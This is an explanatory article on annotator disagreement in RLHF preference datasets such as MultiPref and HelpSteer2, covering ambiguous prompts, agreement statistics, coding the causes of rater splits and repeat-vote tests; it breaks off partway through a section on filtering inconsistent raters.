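# Annotator disagreement over ambiguous prompts in human preference data

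## How preference data are made and how an ambiguous prompt splits the raters

Developers train chat assistants partly on human preferences. A rater, or annotator, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these pairs to score any response, and its scores then guide the assistant's training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write out a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes preference data as the proxy signal for that formula.

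Raters often disagree, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the responses. An ambiguous prompt has several reasonable readings that call for different responses, so two raters can make opposite choices because they read it differently. Ambiguous prompts are one kind of underspecified prompt, meaning a prompt that leaves out something a responder needs in order to choose the best response. A medical question can have a single clear reading and still be underspecified if the best answer depends on whether the person asking is a doctor.

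Suppose ten people rate responses to the prompt "How long is a football game?" Six of them think of association football (soccer, to Americans) and four of American football. Response A gives 90 minutes, Response B gives 60 minutes of playing time, and Response C briefly gives both. The raters prefer A to B by six to four, and all ten are right about the sport they had in mind. They would presumably have agreed if the prompt had named the sport. Response C answers the question for all ten, but it includes a few words about a game the user may not care about.

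### From the prompt to the trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Most of the prompts came from customers, and hired raters wrote the rest. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 preference pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. They then had the language model answer new prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This last stage used no human labels, so if the reward model had learned a misunderstanding from the raters, the finished model could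 learn it too.

The raters were mostly judging answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the user had wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, but conceded that a rater's guess could differ from what the user had in mind. The option to skip does little to help with the football prompt, because it looks like an easy question to raters in both Manchester and Ohio.

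Most InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor each because of cost, which makes this disagreement harder to notice. With one vote per pair, the football prompt would be recorded as a win for A six times in ten and a win for B the other four, and nothing in the data would mark it as disputed.

When several people rate each pair, the rating form affects how much of their disagreement is recorded. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used for early Claude models. A rater who notices both meanings of "football" can choose the tie on the first scale but has to pick a sport on the second. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets with several raters per pair that use other rating methods. In MultiPref, four raters compare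 the two responses and mark one as slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each response separately from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores serves as the preference. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging when raters prefer different responses and at least one of the preferences is more than slight.

Most of this detail disappears before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the judgments to one chosen and one rejected response and fits the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

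P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the exponent is −0.4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.67, or 60%. Scores of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same 60%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. In training, the loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that vote. With these scores, the loss is about 0.51 for a vote for A and 0.91 for a vote for B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all votes.

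A difference of 0.4 fits the football votes almost perfectly, but the formula has no term for the sport a rater was thinking of. Zhang and colleagues found that, in practice, reward models often favor one response nearly as decisively when raters disagree as when they agree.

### Early signs of trouble

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who first applied the method to language models, wrote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that consistent labelling was "difficult for honest labelers (including the authors!)". Their raters had to pick the best of several flawed summaries, and people weighed the flaws differently. This is slightly different from an ambiguous prompt, because everyone knew that the task was to summarise. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would remove all the practical difficulties. They proposed less ambiguous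 labelling tasks, such as asking a rater to describe what is wrong with a summary or to suggest a correction, since two people who disagree about the worst problem may still accept that the other found a problem. Later teams put much of their effort into the raters instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists onboarding with detailed instructions, an open channel to the researchers and regular feedback. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) still gave roughly 65% as the typical agreement between raters on binary comparisons, and linked the disagreement to missing context such as the user's identity or goals.

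### What an agreement rate means

Whether 65% agreement is poor depends on how often raters would agree by guessing. Two raters who choose at random between two responses agree half the time. If they can also choose a tie, and guess evenly among the three options, they agree a third of the time. If they pick the best of four responses at random, they agree a quarter of the time.

Cohen's kappa builds the chance level in. If p is the observed share of agreement and c the share expected by chance, then

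κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. For 65% agreement on an even two-way choice, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.30. The chance level depends on how often each rater picks each side. If two raters each choose the left-hand response 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and an observed 65% then gives a kappa slightly below zero.

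The two sources that Pitis and colleagues cite for their 65% show why this needs care. One is *AlpacaEval*, an evaluation tool whose makers collected four crowd-worker votes on each of about 650 prompts. The other is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers. The table compares their figures with those of Ziegler and colleagues. Its last column applies the kappa formula, assuming for simplicity that guessers use all options equally often.

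| Raters and task | Agreement | Chance level | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues themselves, best of four summaries | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Their hired raters, same task | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Zheng and colleagues, first-turn answers, ties counted | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Same study, only votes without ties | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| *AlpacaEval*, one rater against the majority of three others | 65.7% | 50% | 0.31 |

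Neither source quite measures how often two people agree on a binary choice. The *AlpacaEval* figure compares one person with a small majority, and the 63% in Zheng and colleagues' study includes ties. Without ties, the study's figure is 81%, which probably overstates agreement because many of the closest calls are also removed. Ouyang and colleagues reported 73% agreement among their training raters and 77% in a separate group that had not taken their screening test. Ziegler and colleagues' 61% agreement among themselves is the lowest of these figures, but it is quite respectable given that they had four options.

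Kappa also cannot detect a shortcut that raters share, such as favoring longer responses. In the *AlpacaEval* data, a rule that always picks the longer response matches the human majority 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points less than a person does. If the responses appear in random order, each rater picks the left-hand one about half the time, so the chance level stays at 50% however strongly they all prefer longer responses.

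An overall agreement figure also averages over pairs with very different levels of agreement. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark built on human comparisons, reports unanimous votes on 28.8% of the pairs that several people judged and even splits on 24.3%. Finding ambiguous prompts requires the votes on each pair as well as the overall figure.

Cohen's kappa assumes two raters who both judge every item, which real preference data may not have. *Gender Bias and Property Taxes* (2024), a study of appeal hearings, uses Krippendorff's alpha for groups of three or more annotators with some votes missing. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which counts a reversal from one strong preference to the opposite one far more than a small difference in strength. They get 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so agreement is better than chance but not by a wide margin.

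Agreement is lower on the football prompt. The ten raters form 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on A and 6 on B, so 21 of the 45 pairs agree, or 47%. By this measure, ten attentive people who know the answer agree no more often than if they had picked at random, which would give about 50%.

### Four ways to get the same vote

Raters can split six to four for reasons other than reading the prompt differently. Zhang and colleagues found that unclear prompts accounted for roughly a fifth of the disagreements they examined. In one example from HelpSteer2, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while the other acted as the server and printed a command prompt. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request.

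When raters agree on what the user asked, any remaining disagreement is a matter of taste. Suppose the prompt had said "association football", and one response reads "90 minutes" while another adds the two halves, the break and stoppage time. Six raters prefer the short response and four prefer the full one. Zhang and colleagues found many disagreements of this sort, for instance over a 356-word and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. But taste is hard to separate from underspecification. They classify disagreements about technical depth as response style, yet a rater who prefers the simpler account of Schrödinger's cat may be guessing who is asking. In that case the disagreement comes from missing information at least as much as from taste.

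Raters can also disagree because some of them miss an error. Suppose both responses say 90 minutes, but one wrongly adds that each half lasts 40. Six raters might catch the mistake while four reward the extra detail. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect and that people differ in how much an error bothers them. A fact-check would settle most such votes, but it wouldn't settle the choice between A and B in the original example, because both answers are true.

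The last cause is careless or unstable rating. People click without reading, get tired, or would answer differently tomorrow. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement, cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Pure guessing produces a convincing-looking split quite easily: ten coin flips come out six to four, in one direction or the other, 41% of the time. (Haste can also raise agreement. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their raters simply checked whether a summary copied sentences from the source, which is quick, and which would make those raters agree for a poor reason.)

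Researchers in language annotation had sorted such causes well before RLHF. In Aroyo and Welty's 2015 scheme, described in Jayaweera and Dorr's *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), disagreement comes from the item, unclear guidelines or the annotators. Xu and Jurgens similarly divide the causes into data, task and annotator. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. Another scheme they review, by Sandri and colleagues (2023), is closer to the list above. Its categories are sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. It has no separate category for a missed error in a response, perhaps because Sandri and colleagues tested it on offensive language, where annotators judge a text rather than an answer that could be wrong.

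Preference data don't quite fit the older division, because the prompt is part of the item and also defines the task. Instructing raters to assume that every user lives in the United States would make the football prompt unambiguous without changing its wording. Xu and Jurgens make the general point that a text can be ambiguous under one formulation of the task and clear under another.

None of these causes leaves its own mark on the tally. Pitis and colleagues model a rater as someone who first infers an intent from the prompt and then chooses a response in light of that intent. Only the choice reaches the dataset. Write s for the share of raters who think of association football, a for the chance that such a rater votes for the first response, and b for the same chance among everyone else. The expected share of votes for the first response is then

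s × a + (1 − s) × b

In the original example, s is 0.6, a is 1 and b is 0, which gives 60%. In the taste example, everyone has the same sport in mind, so s is 1 and a is 0.6, which also gives 60%. In the missed-error example, a is 0.6 because 60% of raters notice the mistake. For careless rating, suppose that all the raters would prefer the first response if they read it, but four in five click at random. The first response then gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Using a thousand raters instead of ten would make the estimate much more precise but would not show which of these causes produced it.

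Votes on many other prompts help somewhat, since a rater who disagrees with the others on every prompt is probably not reading. Statistical methods that estimate each annotator's reliability, which go back to 1979, use this kind of evidence. But as Xu and Jurgens explain, these methods assume that each item has one true label and treat any other label as annotator error. Applied to the football prompt, they would count four competent raters as mistaken. Jayaweera and Dorr studied a related task, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, and say that no established method separates ambiguity in the text from poor guidelines or annotator behaviour. To tell the causes apart, a researcher has to find out which sport each rater had in mind, or how the same raters vote once the prompt names a sport.

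## Counting how much disagreement comes from unclear prompts

Asking every rater what they had in mind is expensive, and for most existing datasets it is too late. A cheaper method is to read a sample of the disputed pairs and judge why the raters split. It has five steps:

1. Keep every rater's vote on every pair.
2. Select the pairs on which the votes diverge.
3. Draw a random sample of those pairs.
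4. Have several people independently write down the likely causes of each split. Social scientists call this coding, and the people who do it coders.
5. Report how well the coders agreed, along with the shares they found.

Zhang and colleagues' coders attributed about a fifth of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to an unclear prompt. That is roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. These are the best figures to start from, but the sample was small, and the true share could plausibly be much higher or lower.

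### Keeping the votes

Counting disagreement requires separate votes from several annotators on each pair. According to Zhang and colleagues, public preference datasets before their work either had one annotator per pair or merged several votes into a single label. With the help of the datasets' creators, they released the individual votes already collected for two existing datasets. One of these was HelpSteer2, whose standard release has about 10,000 pairs, while the full version has about 12,000. Its makers had dropped the pairs with high disagreement from the standard release, so a count based on that release misses the worst disputes.

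It also helps to keep a code that identifies each rater. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) could not use HelpSteer2 to compare groups of raters because it lacks rater identities. PRISM, another preference dataset, was unsuitable because only one participant rates each conversation. MultiPref was suitable. It contains 10,461 pairs and 41,844 votes, according to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), and each pair has two votes from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts.

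Most splits in MultiPref involve disagreement among the experts or among the crowdworkers, not just between the two groups. Jha found that the two experts disagree with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time (about 265 pairs, or 2.5% of the dataset). In every other diverging pair, at least two members of the same group voted differently.

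### Selecting the diverging pairs

A pair counts as diverging if each response has at least one rater who prefers it, and at least one of those preferences is more than slight. For example, a pair diverges if two raters call Response A significantly better, one calls Response B slightly better and one declares a tie. It doesn't diverge if one rater slightly prefers A, another slightly prefers B and the other two declare ties. It also doesn't diverge if two raters strongly prefer A and the other two declare ties, because nobody preferred B.

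In HelpSteer2, a one-point gap between a rater's two scores counts as a slight preference, and a gap of two or more counts as a significant one. A rater who gives the responses 4 and 2 therefore significantly prefers the first. If a second rater gives them 3 and 4, the pair diverges because that rater slightly prefers the second response.

By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. A stricter rule requires a significant preference on each side. In the test sets that Zhang and colleagues held back from training, 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%) met it. They report 0.11% for all of MultiPref, which is hard to reconcile with 74 in 500 and is probably a misprint.

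It would be a mistake to conclude that the MultiPref prompts are more contentious. The rating forms differ, and so does the number of raters. If a share p of all potential raters would choose A and nobody declares a tie, the chance that n raters include at least one vote for each response is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the football prompt, where p is 0.6, the chance that raters split is 72% with three raters, 84% with four and 91% with five. Less common readings are easier to miss. If only one person in ten takes the second reading, four raters will split about 34% of the time, and otherwise the pair will look undisputed. A comparison of two datasets should therefore sample the same number of votes per pair from each.

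If each of four raters has a one-in-ten chance of clicking the wrong button, they will split about 34% of the time even when they all agree about which response is better. A divergence rate of 39% could therefore come from real disagreement or from mild carelessness.

Measured disagreement also depends on who the raters are. HelpSteer2 recruited only people based in the United States, whereas MultiPref required fluent English. The football prompt might produce no split in HelpSteer2, since nearly all the raters would think of the same sport, but it would still be ambiguous because a user in Manchester could mean a different one.

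### Coding the causes

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and used them to develop a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three authors then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they could apply the list consistently. Coders could assign more than one cause to a pair. The table shows how often each cause appeared among the diverging pairs.

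| Cause | What the raters appear to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid interpretation of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists, headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the user | 10% | 10% |
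| Refusal, safety | Declining because a request seems unsafe | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal, capabilities | Declining because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to decline at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two ways of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, made-up content or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

The first cause is narrower than its name suggests. It applies when the two responses address "distinct, valid interpretations of the task", so it counts ambiguous prompts. Disagreement over a prompt that has one interpretation but doesn't say who is asking would more naturally fall under complexity or verbosity.

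The causes overlap, so adding their percentages counts some pairs more than once. Each column sums to about 160%, or 1.6 causes per pair. Some of this overlap seems to come from refusals, which usually get one code for the reason and another for the form. The rest comes from pairs with several real differences, such as two responses that interpret the prompt differently and are also of very different lengths. Zhang and colleagues do not report which causes occur together, so anywhere from none to all of the 20% in MultiPref could have a second cause. Where there is a second cause, rewording the prompt may not settle the disagreement, because a rater who dislikes long answers will still dislike them once the prompt is clear.

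The mix of prompts also affects the shares. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers, which is probably why a quarter of its diverging pairs are disputes about refusals, against 4% in HelpSteer2. If none of those pairs is also underspecified, removing the refusal disputes from MultiPref would raise the share of underspecified pairs from 20% to 27% (20/75), even though no prompt had become less clear.

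The three coders agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting two coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. Zhang and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. They calculated it with a measure called MASI, which gives partial credit when the sets overlap. For example, if one coder chooses underspecification and verbosity and another chooses only verbosity, they get a third of the credit. These figures cover all ten causes together. Coders may well find it easier to agree that one answer is longer than that a prompt has two reasonable readings, so agreement on underspecification may be lower than the overall figure. A repeat of the exercise could check this by reporting kappa for underspecification separately.

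### From diverging pairs to all pairs

Multiplying the share of pairs that diverge by the share of those that coders attributed to an unclear prompt gives these pairs' share of the whole dataset. This is 0.39 × 0.20 = 7.8% for MultiPref, or around 800 pairs, and 0.24 × 0.22 = 5.3% for HelpSteer2, or around 600 pairs.

The first number in each product is very precise because it comes from every pair in the dataset, but the second comes from a few dozen pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether their frequencies are based on the 100 pairs they used to develop the list or on the 50 that three people coded. Fifty looks more likely because every HelpSteer2 percentage is even, as it must be when each pair counts for 2%. With 100 pairs, all eight nonzero percentages would be even by chance only about once in 256 tries. The MultiPref percentages are also even, except for one figure of 5%,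 which is impossible with 50 pairs and may be another misprint. Fifty is also the more cautious assumption. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for both sample sizes, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that diverge | 39% | 24% |
| Of those, underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Interval if 50 pairs were coded | 11% to 33% | 13% to 35% |
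| Interval if 100 pairs were coded | 13% to 29% | 15% to 31% |
| Underspecified and diverging, as a share of all pairs | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| Interval if 50 pairs were coded | 4.4% to 12.9% | 3.1% to 8.5% |
| Interval if 100 pairs were coded | 5.2% to 11.3% | 3.6% to 7.5% |

In samples of 50, the difference between 20% and 22% is a single pair. The datasets' overall shares differ mainly because more MultiPref pairs diverge, and their intervals still overlap. A team would need to code about 250 diverging pairs to estimate a share of about 20% to within five percentage points. That is perhaps a few days' work for three people, and it seems well worth doing before anyone redesigns a labelling process around the result.

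The 8% and 5% figures count only the pairs in which raters disagreed and a coder attributed the disagreement to the prompt. They don't measure the share of ambiguous prompts in the data, because a prompt with two readings can produce no disagreement if both responses, or all four raters, take the same one.

### Why the share could be higher

The complexity category may also include disagreement caused by unclear prompts, since raters who disagree about technical depth may be making different guesses about who is asking. If all complexity disputes were counted as underspecified, and no pair already had both codes, the share of diverging pairs attributed to underspecification would rise to 30% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, or about 12% and 8% of all pairs.

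Some verbosity disputes may also come from unclear prompts. The necklace question leaves unclear who the necklace is for and whether the user wants a quick opinion or help thinking it through, so what looks like a dispute about length may come from different assumptions about the user. A rater who imagines someone standing in a shop will favor the short answer. Also counting every verbosity dispute as a result of an unclear prompt would raise the share of all pairs to at most 27% in MultiPref and 18% in HelpSteer2. These upper bounds are almost certainly far too high, since many people simply prefer shorter answers, but they show how much the estimate depends on how coders classify verbosity disputes.

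The refusals also include a borderline case, a prompt that asks, in scrambled spelling, for three times nine minus seven. One response says the expression is impossible to evaluate, and the other offers a possible interpretation. Zhang and colleagues classify this case under capabilities, although the problem plainly began with an unclear prompt.

Including these pairs broadens the count from prompts with two readings to prompts that leave something out. The narrower count is better for measuring how often raters interpreted a prompt differently, while the broader one is more useful for deciding how much extra context to collect from users.

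### Why the share could be lower

The coders saw the prompt, the responses and the votes but did not talk to the raters, so they had to infer how the raters understood the prompt. Raters may all have understood a prompt in the same way even when the two responses reflect different interpretations of it. In the PostgreSQL example, every rater might have wanted a working imitation, and some might have voted for the other response because the imitation looked broken.

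A related problem is that the ten causes don't include careless rating. The errors category covers mistakes in the responses, not raters who didn't read them. Any two responses differ in some way, so a coder explaining a split caused by a stray click can usually attribute it to a difference in length, format or interpretation. This could inflate every row of the table, including the first. The omission also weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, because their method couldn't record the most ordinary kind of annotator error.

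As a control, the team could mix in pairs on which the raters agreed, hide the votes, and ask the coders what the raters might have disagreed about. If the coders find two readings of the prompt in 2% of the agreed pairs and 20% of the disputed ones, the different readings probably contribute to the disagreement. If the figure for agreed pairs is 10% instead, perhaps half of the 20% is coincidence.

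Another check is to show some raters the same pair twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that single anonymous votes cannot separate stable disagreement from random variation. They also prove that the two can be separated by comparing how often two people disagree with how often one person contradicts their own earlier vote. Repeated votes would identify much of the carelessness, but they would not separate different readings of a prompt from different tastes, since someone who takes a prompt to be about American football today will probably do so tomorrow.

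If a team has some idea of its coders' error rates, it can correct the share directly. Let o be the share the coders report, c the chance that they catch a real case, and f the chance that they wrongly flag a pair that isn't one. The true share is then

(o − f) / (c − f)

If coders attribute 20% of disagreements to unclear prompts, the true share depends on how often they err. If they catch 60% of the real cases and wrongly flag 5% of the others, it is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 27%. If they catch 90% and wrongly flag 10%, it is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%. These error rates are invented, but neither pair is far-fetched for such a subtle judgment, and they shift the estimate about as much as sampling error does.

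Asking raters for their reasons as they choose helps only if the form lists the right reasons. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters explained each choice by selecting more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. The chosen reason was only weakly associated with whether the raters agreed (p = 0.055, just short of the usual significance threshold). On the football prompt, the six people thinking of soccer and the four thinking of American football could all truthfully select "more accurate". The form would be more useful if raters used it to record what they took the prompt to mean.

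### The "over 75%" figure

Zhang and colleagues also write that factors such as complexity, verbosity or interpretations of underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. Because that figure covers more than unclear prompts, multiplying it by 39% to estimate the share of MultiPref that unclear prompts affect would give 29%, nearly four times what the coding supports.

The 75% figure combines different readings of the prompt with differences in taste, and clearer prompts would settle only the disputes over readings. If the figure covers all the style causes plus underspecification, then at least 55% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, and 53% in HelpSteer2, involve style and have no underspecification code. Taste, or what the coders took for taste, is therefore much the larger part. "Influenced" is also weaker than "caused", since a pair can have several causes.

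The 75% figure does support the argument it was originally used for, that not every minority vote should be treated as noise. That argument depends little on whether the minority read the prompt differently or had different tastes, but someone deciding whether to rewrite prompts needs to know which it was.

### Newer data

Both datasets contain responses from models that are now more than two years old. Current assistants might more often cover both readings of a prompt or ask which one the user meant, which would change what raters disagree about. It is hard to guess whether the share of disagreement that comes from unclear prompts would rise or fall.

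Recent work on these datasets has mostly addressed other questions. Jha measures how often groups of raters disagree but doesn't look for causes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on the proportion of raters who chose each response in MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and a fourth dataset. It treats a 60% vote the same way regardless of why the raters disagreed.

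HelpSteer3 would be the natural dataset for repeating the coding. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 pairs, each rated by three to five people from a pool of over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions. For its general prompts, 57% of the raters were in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom, so there would be a fair chance of them disagreeing about the football prompt. The reported weighted kappa is 0.89, compared with less than 0.4 for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 when all their votes are included.

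That does not mean the prompts became clear, because Wang and colleagues filtered the votes before calculating kappa. They kept only the three votes on each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. Suppose five people vote −2, −2, −2, 2 and 2 on the football answers. The filter discards the last two votes and leaves a unanimous pair. If three people vote −2, −2 and 2, the filter removes the pair. Wang and colleagues say large disagreements suggest an overly subjective task or raters who missed something important. A prompt with two readings is a different cause of disagreement, but the filter treats it the same way. A replication would have to start from the unfiltered votes.

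HelpSteer3 includes a short written justification for each preference, which the older count lacked. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords and found words related to correctness in 49% of them and words related to length or detail in 31%. Those percentages cover all preferences, not just disputed ones. A keyword search would also miss the football problem, because a rater thinking of American football would call 90 minutes "incorrect" and the search would file that under correctness. A person reading the two sides' justifications together would probably spot the misunderstanding quickly.

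Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the ambiguity in a question. This should increase agreement on pairs where one response mentions both sports. The guideline doesn't help raters choose when one response answers 90 minutes and the other 60, so the split would remain on those pairs.

Many HelpSteer3 prompts are the latest message in a longer conversation, and Wang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies with newly generated ones while leaving the user's messages unchanged. A user who wrote "make the second one shorter" may be referring to a list that no longer exists. Wang and colleagues checked about a hundred of these conversations and judged such problems rare. But in a sample of 50 disputed pairs, two or three such cases would shift the share of disagreement attributed to unclear prompts by several percentage points,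 so coders should record them separately from prompts that the user left unclear.

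## Testing whether different readings cause a disagreement

Coders who explain a disagreement using only the prompt, the responses and the votes are guessing what the raters were thinking. A team can check in two ways. It can show the same raters the same pair again, which separates consistent views from inconsistent ones, or it can supply the information the prompt left out and see whether the raters then agree. Results so far suggest that inconsistent rating is common and that added context makes raters agree slightly more often. No experiment has shown how much of the original disagreement came from different readings of the prompt.

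### Asking the same rater twice

Imagine a pair on which the votes split evenly. Every rater may have tossed a coin, or half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Repeated votes can tell these cases apart, and Saravanan and colleagues prove an exact formula for doing so:

disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = persistent variation / 2

Disagreement between raters is the chance that two different people vote differently, and disagreement within a rater is the chance that one person votes differently on two occasions. Persistent variation is the variance across raters of each rater's average vote over many repetitions, with a vote for A counted as +1 and a vote for B as −1. A rater who always chooses A averages 1, one who always chooses B averages −1, and one who tosses a coin averages 0.

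Two votes have a product of +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so the chance of a mismatch is (1 − average product)/2. The average product is the square of the overall mean vote for two different raters, and the mean of the squared individual averages for one rater voting twice. Subtracting the same-rater mismatch rate from the different-rater rate therefore leaves half the variance of the raters' individual averages.

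The table applies the formula to four even splits.

| Who is voting | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement within a rater | Persistent variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two fixed camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Half toss coins, half belong to two equal camps | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Everyone sees a tie, but the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 0 |

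If each rater casts one forced, anonymous vote, all four cases look the same however many people vote. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such votes show only the overall share for each response. At an even split, the persistent variation and the share of hidden ties could each be anything from 0 to 1. Any test that uses only these votes to choose between two such explanations will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

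Repeated votes don't separate annotators who choose at random from those who see a tie, because someone who sees a tie but is forced to choose might pick A today and B next week. Offering a tie option solves that problem.

### What stable disagreement can mean

Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent variation may reflect lasting values or a hidden interpretation of the task, and that their formula cannot distinguish between the two.

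Carelessness can also look like a stable difference. In the earlier case, one rater in five reads the responses and always prefers A, while the rest always click at random. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time, and a rater contradicts their own earlier vote 40% of the time on average, so the gap is eight points. That gives a persistent variation of 0.16, even though everyone who read the responses agreed.

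Unstable votes don't rule out two readings either, because one person can switch between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a rater in the PRISM dataset who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54. They suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what comes to mind. They also warn that consistency checks miss stable differences in interpretation. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass.

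The formula assumes that a rater's two votes are independent once that person's general leaning is fixed, but memory breaks this assumption. If raters who vote at random remember and repeat their earlier vote half the time, they disagree with themselves 25% of the time instead of 50%. The formula then gives a persistent variation of 0.5 when the true value is 0. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, which has no memory effects.

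### How often people change their minds

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their own choices, which is rarely measured for preference pairs. Participants compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The 95% interval is about 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if it accounted for all the judgments coming from only ten people. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight, but with so few repeats that difference could easily be chance.

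These raters had written the queries, so they presumably knew what they had meant. Misunderstanding the user probably doesn't explain the other 32%, though some of those cases may be ties on the second occasion rather than reversals. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so there is no figure for disagreement between raters to put into the formula. The 65% agreement that Pitis and colleagues call typical implies 35% disagreement between raters. If both figures came from the same pairs, the gap would be three points and the persistent variation 0.06. The figures come from very different tasks, so 0.06 is not an estimate, but it would be rash to assume that most ordinary disagreement is stable.

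A team can collect the missing figures fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The formula also requires a second person's vote on those 500 items, which would add another $250.

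Comparing disagreement between raters with disagreement within a rater takes many votes. If people disagree with each other 35% of the time and with themselves 30% of the time, 500 repeats and 500 second votes would estimate the gap only to within about six points either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish a real five-point gap from zero. Getting within two points would take roughly 4,200 of each. Most projects can't get a precise result for a single pair, since four raters who each vote twice can produce only five possible values for disagreement within a rater. It is more practical to average over many pairs, or over all the pairs that share a suspected cause.

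Rewording a repeated prompt would make it harder for raters to recognise, but it could also change how they interpret it. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning, and found that 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in other words. The rater may have scored inconsistently, or the different wording may have suggested a different request. Repeating the exact prompt avoids differences in wording as a possible cause.

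### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. This result is relevant to preference data, but the figure needs explanation.

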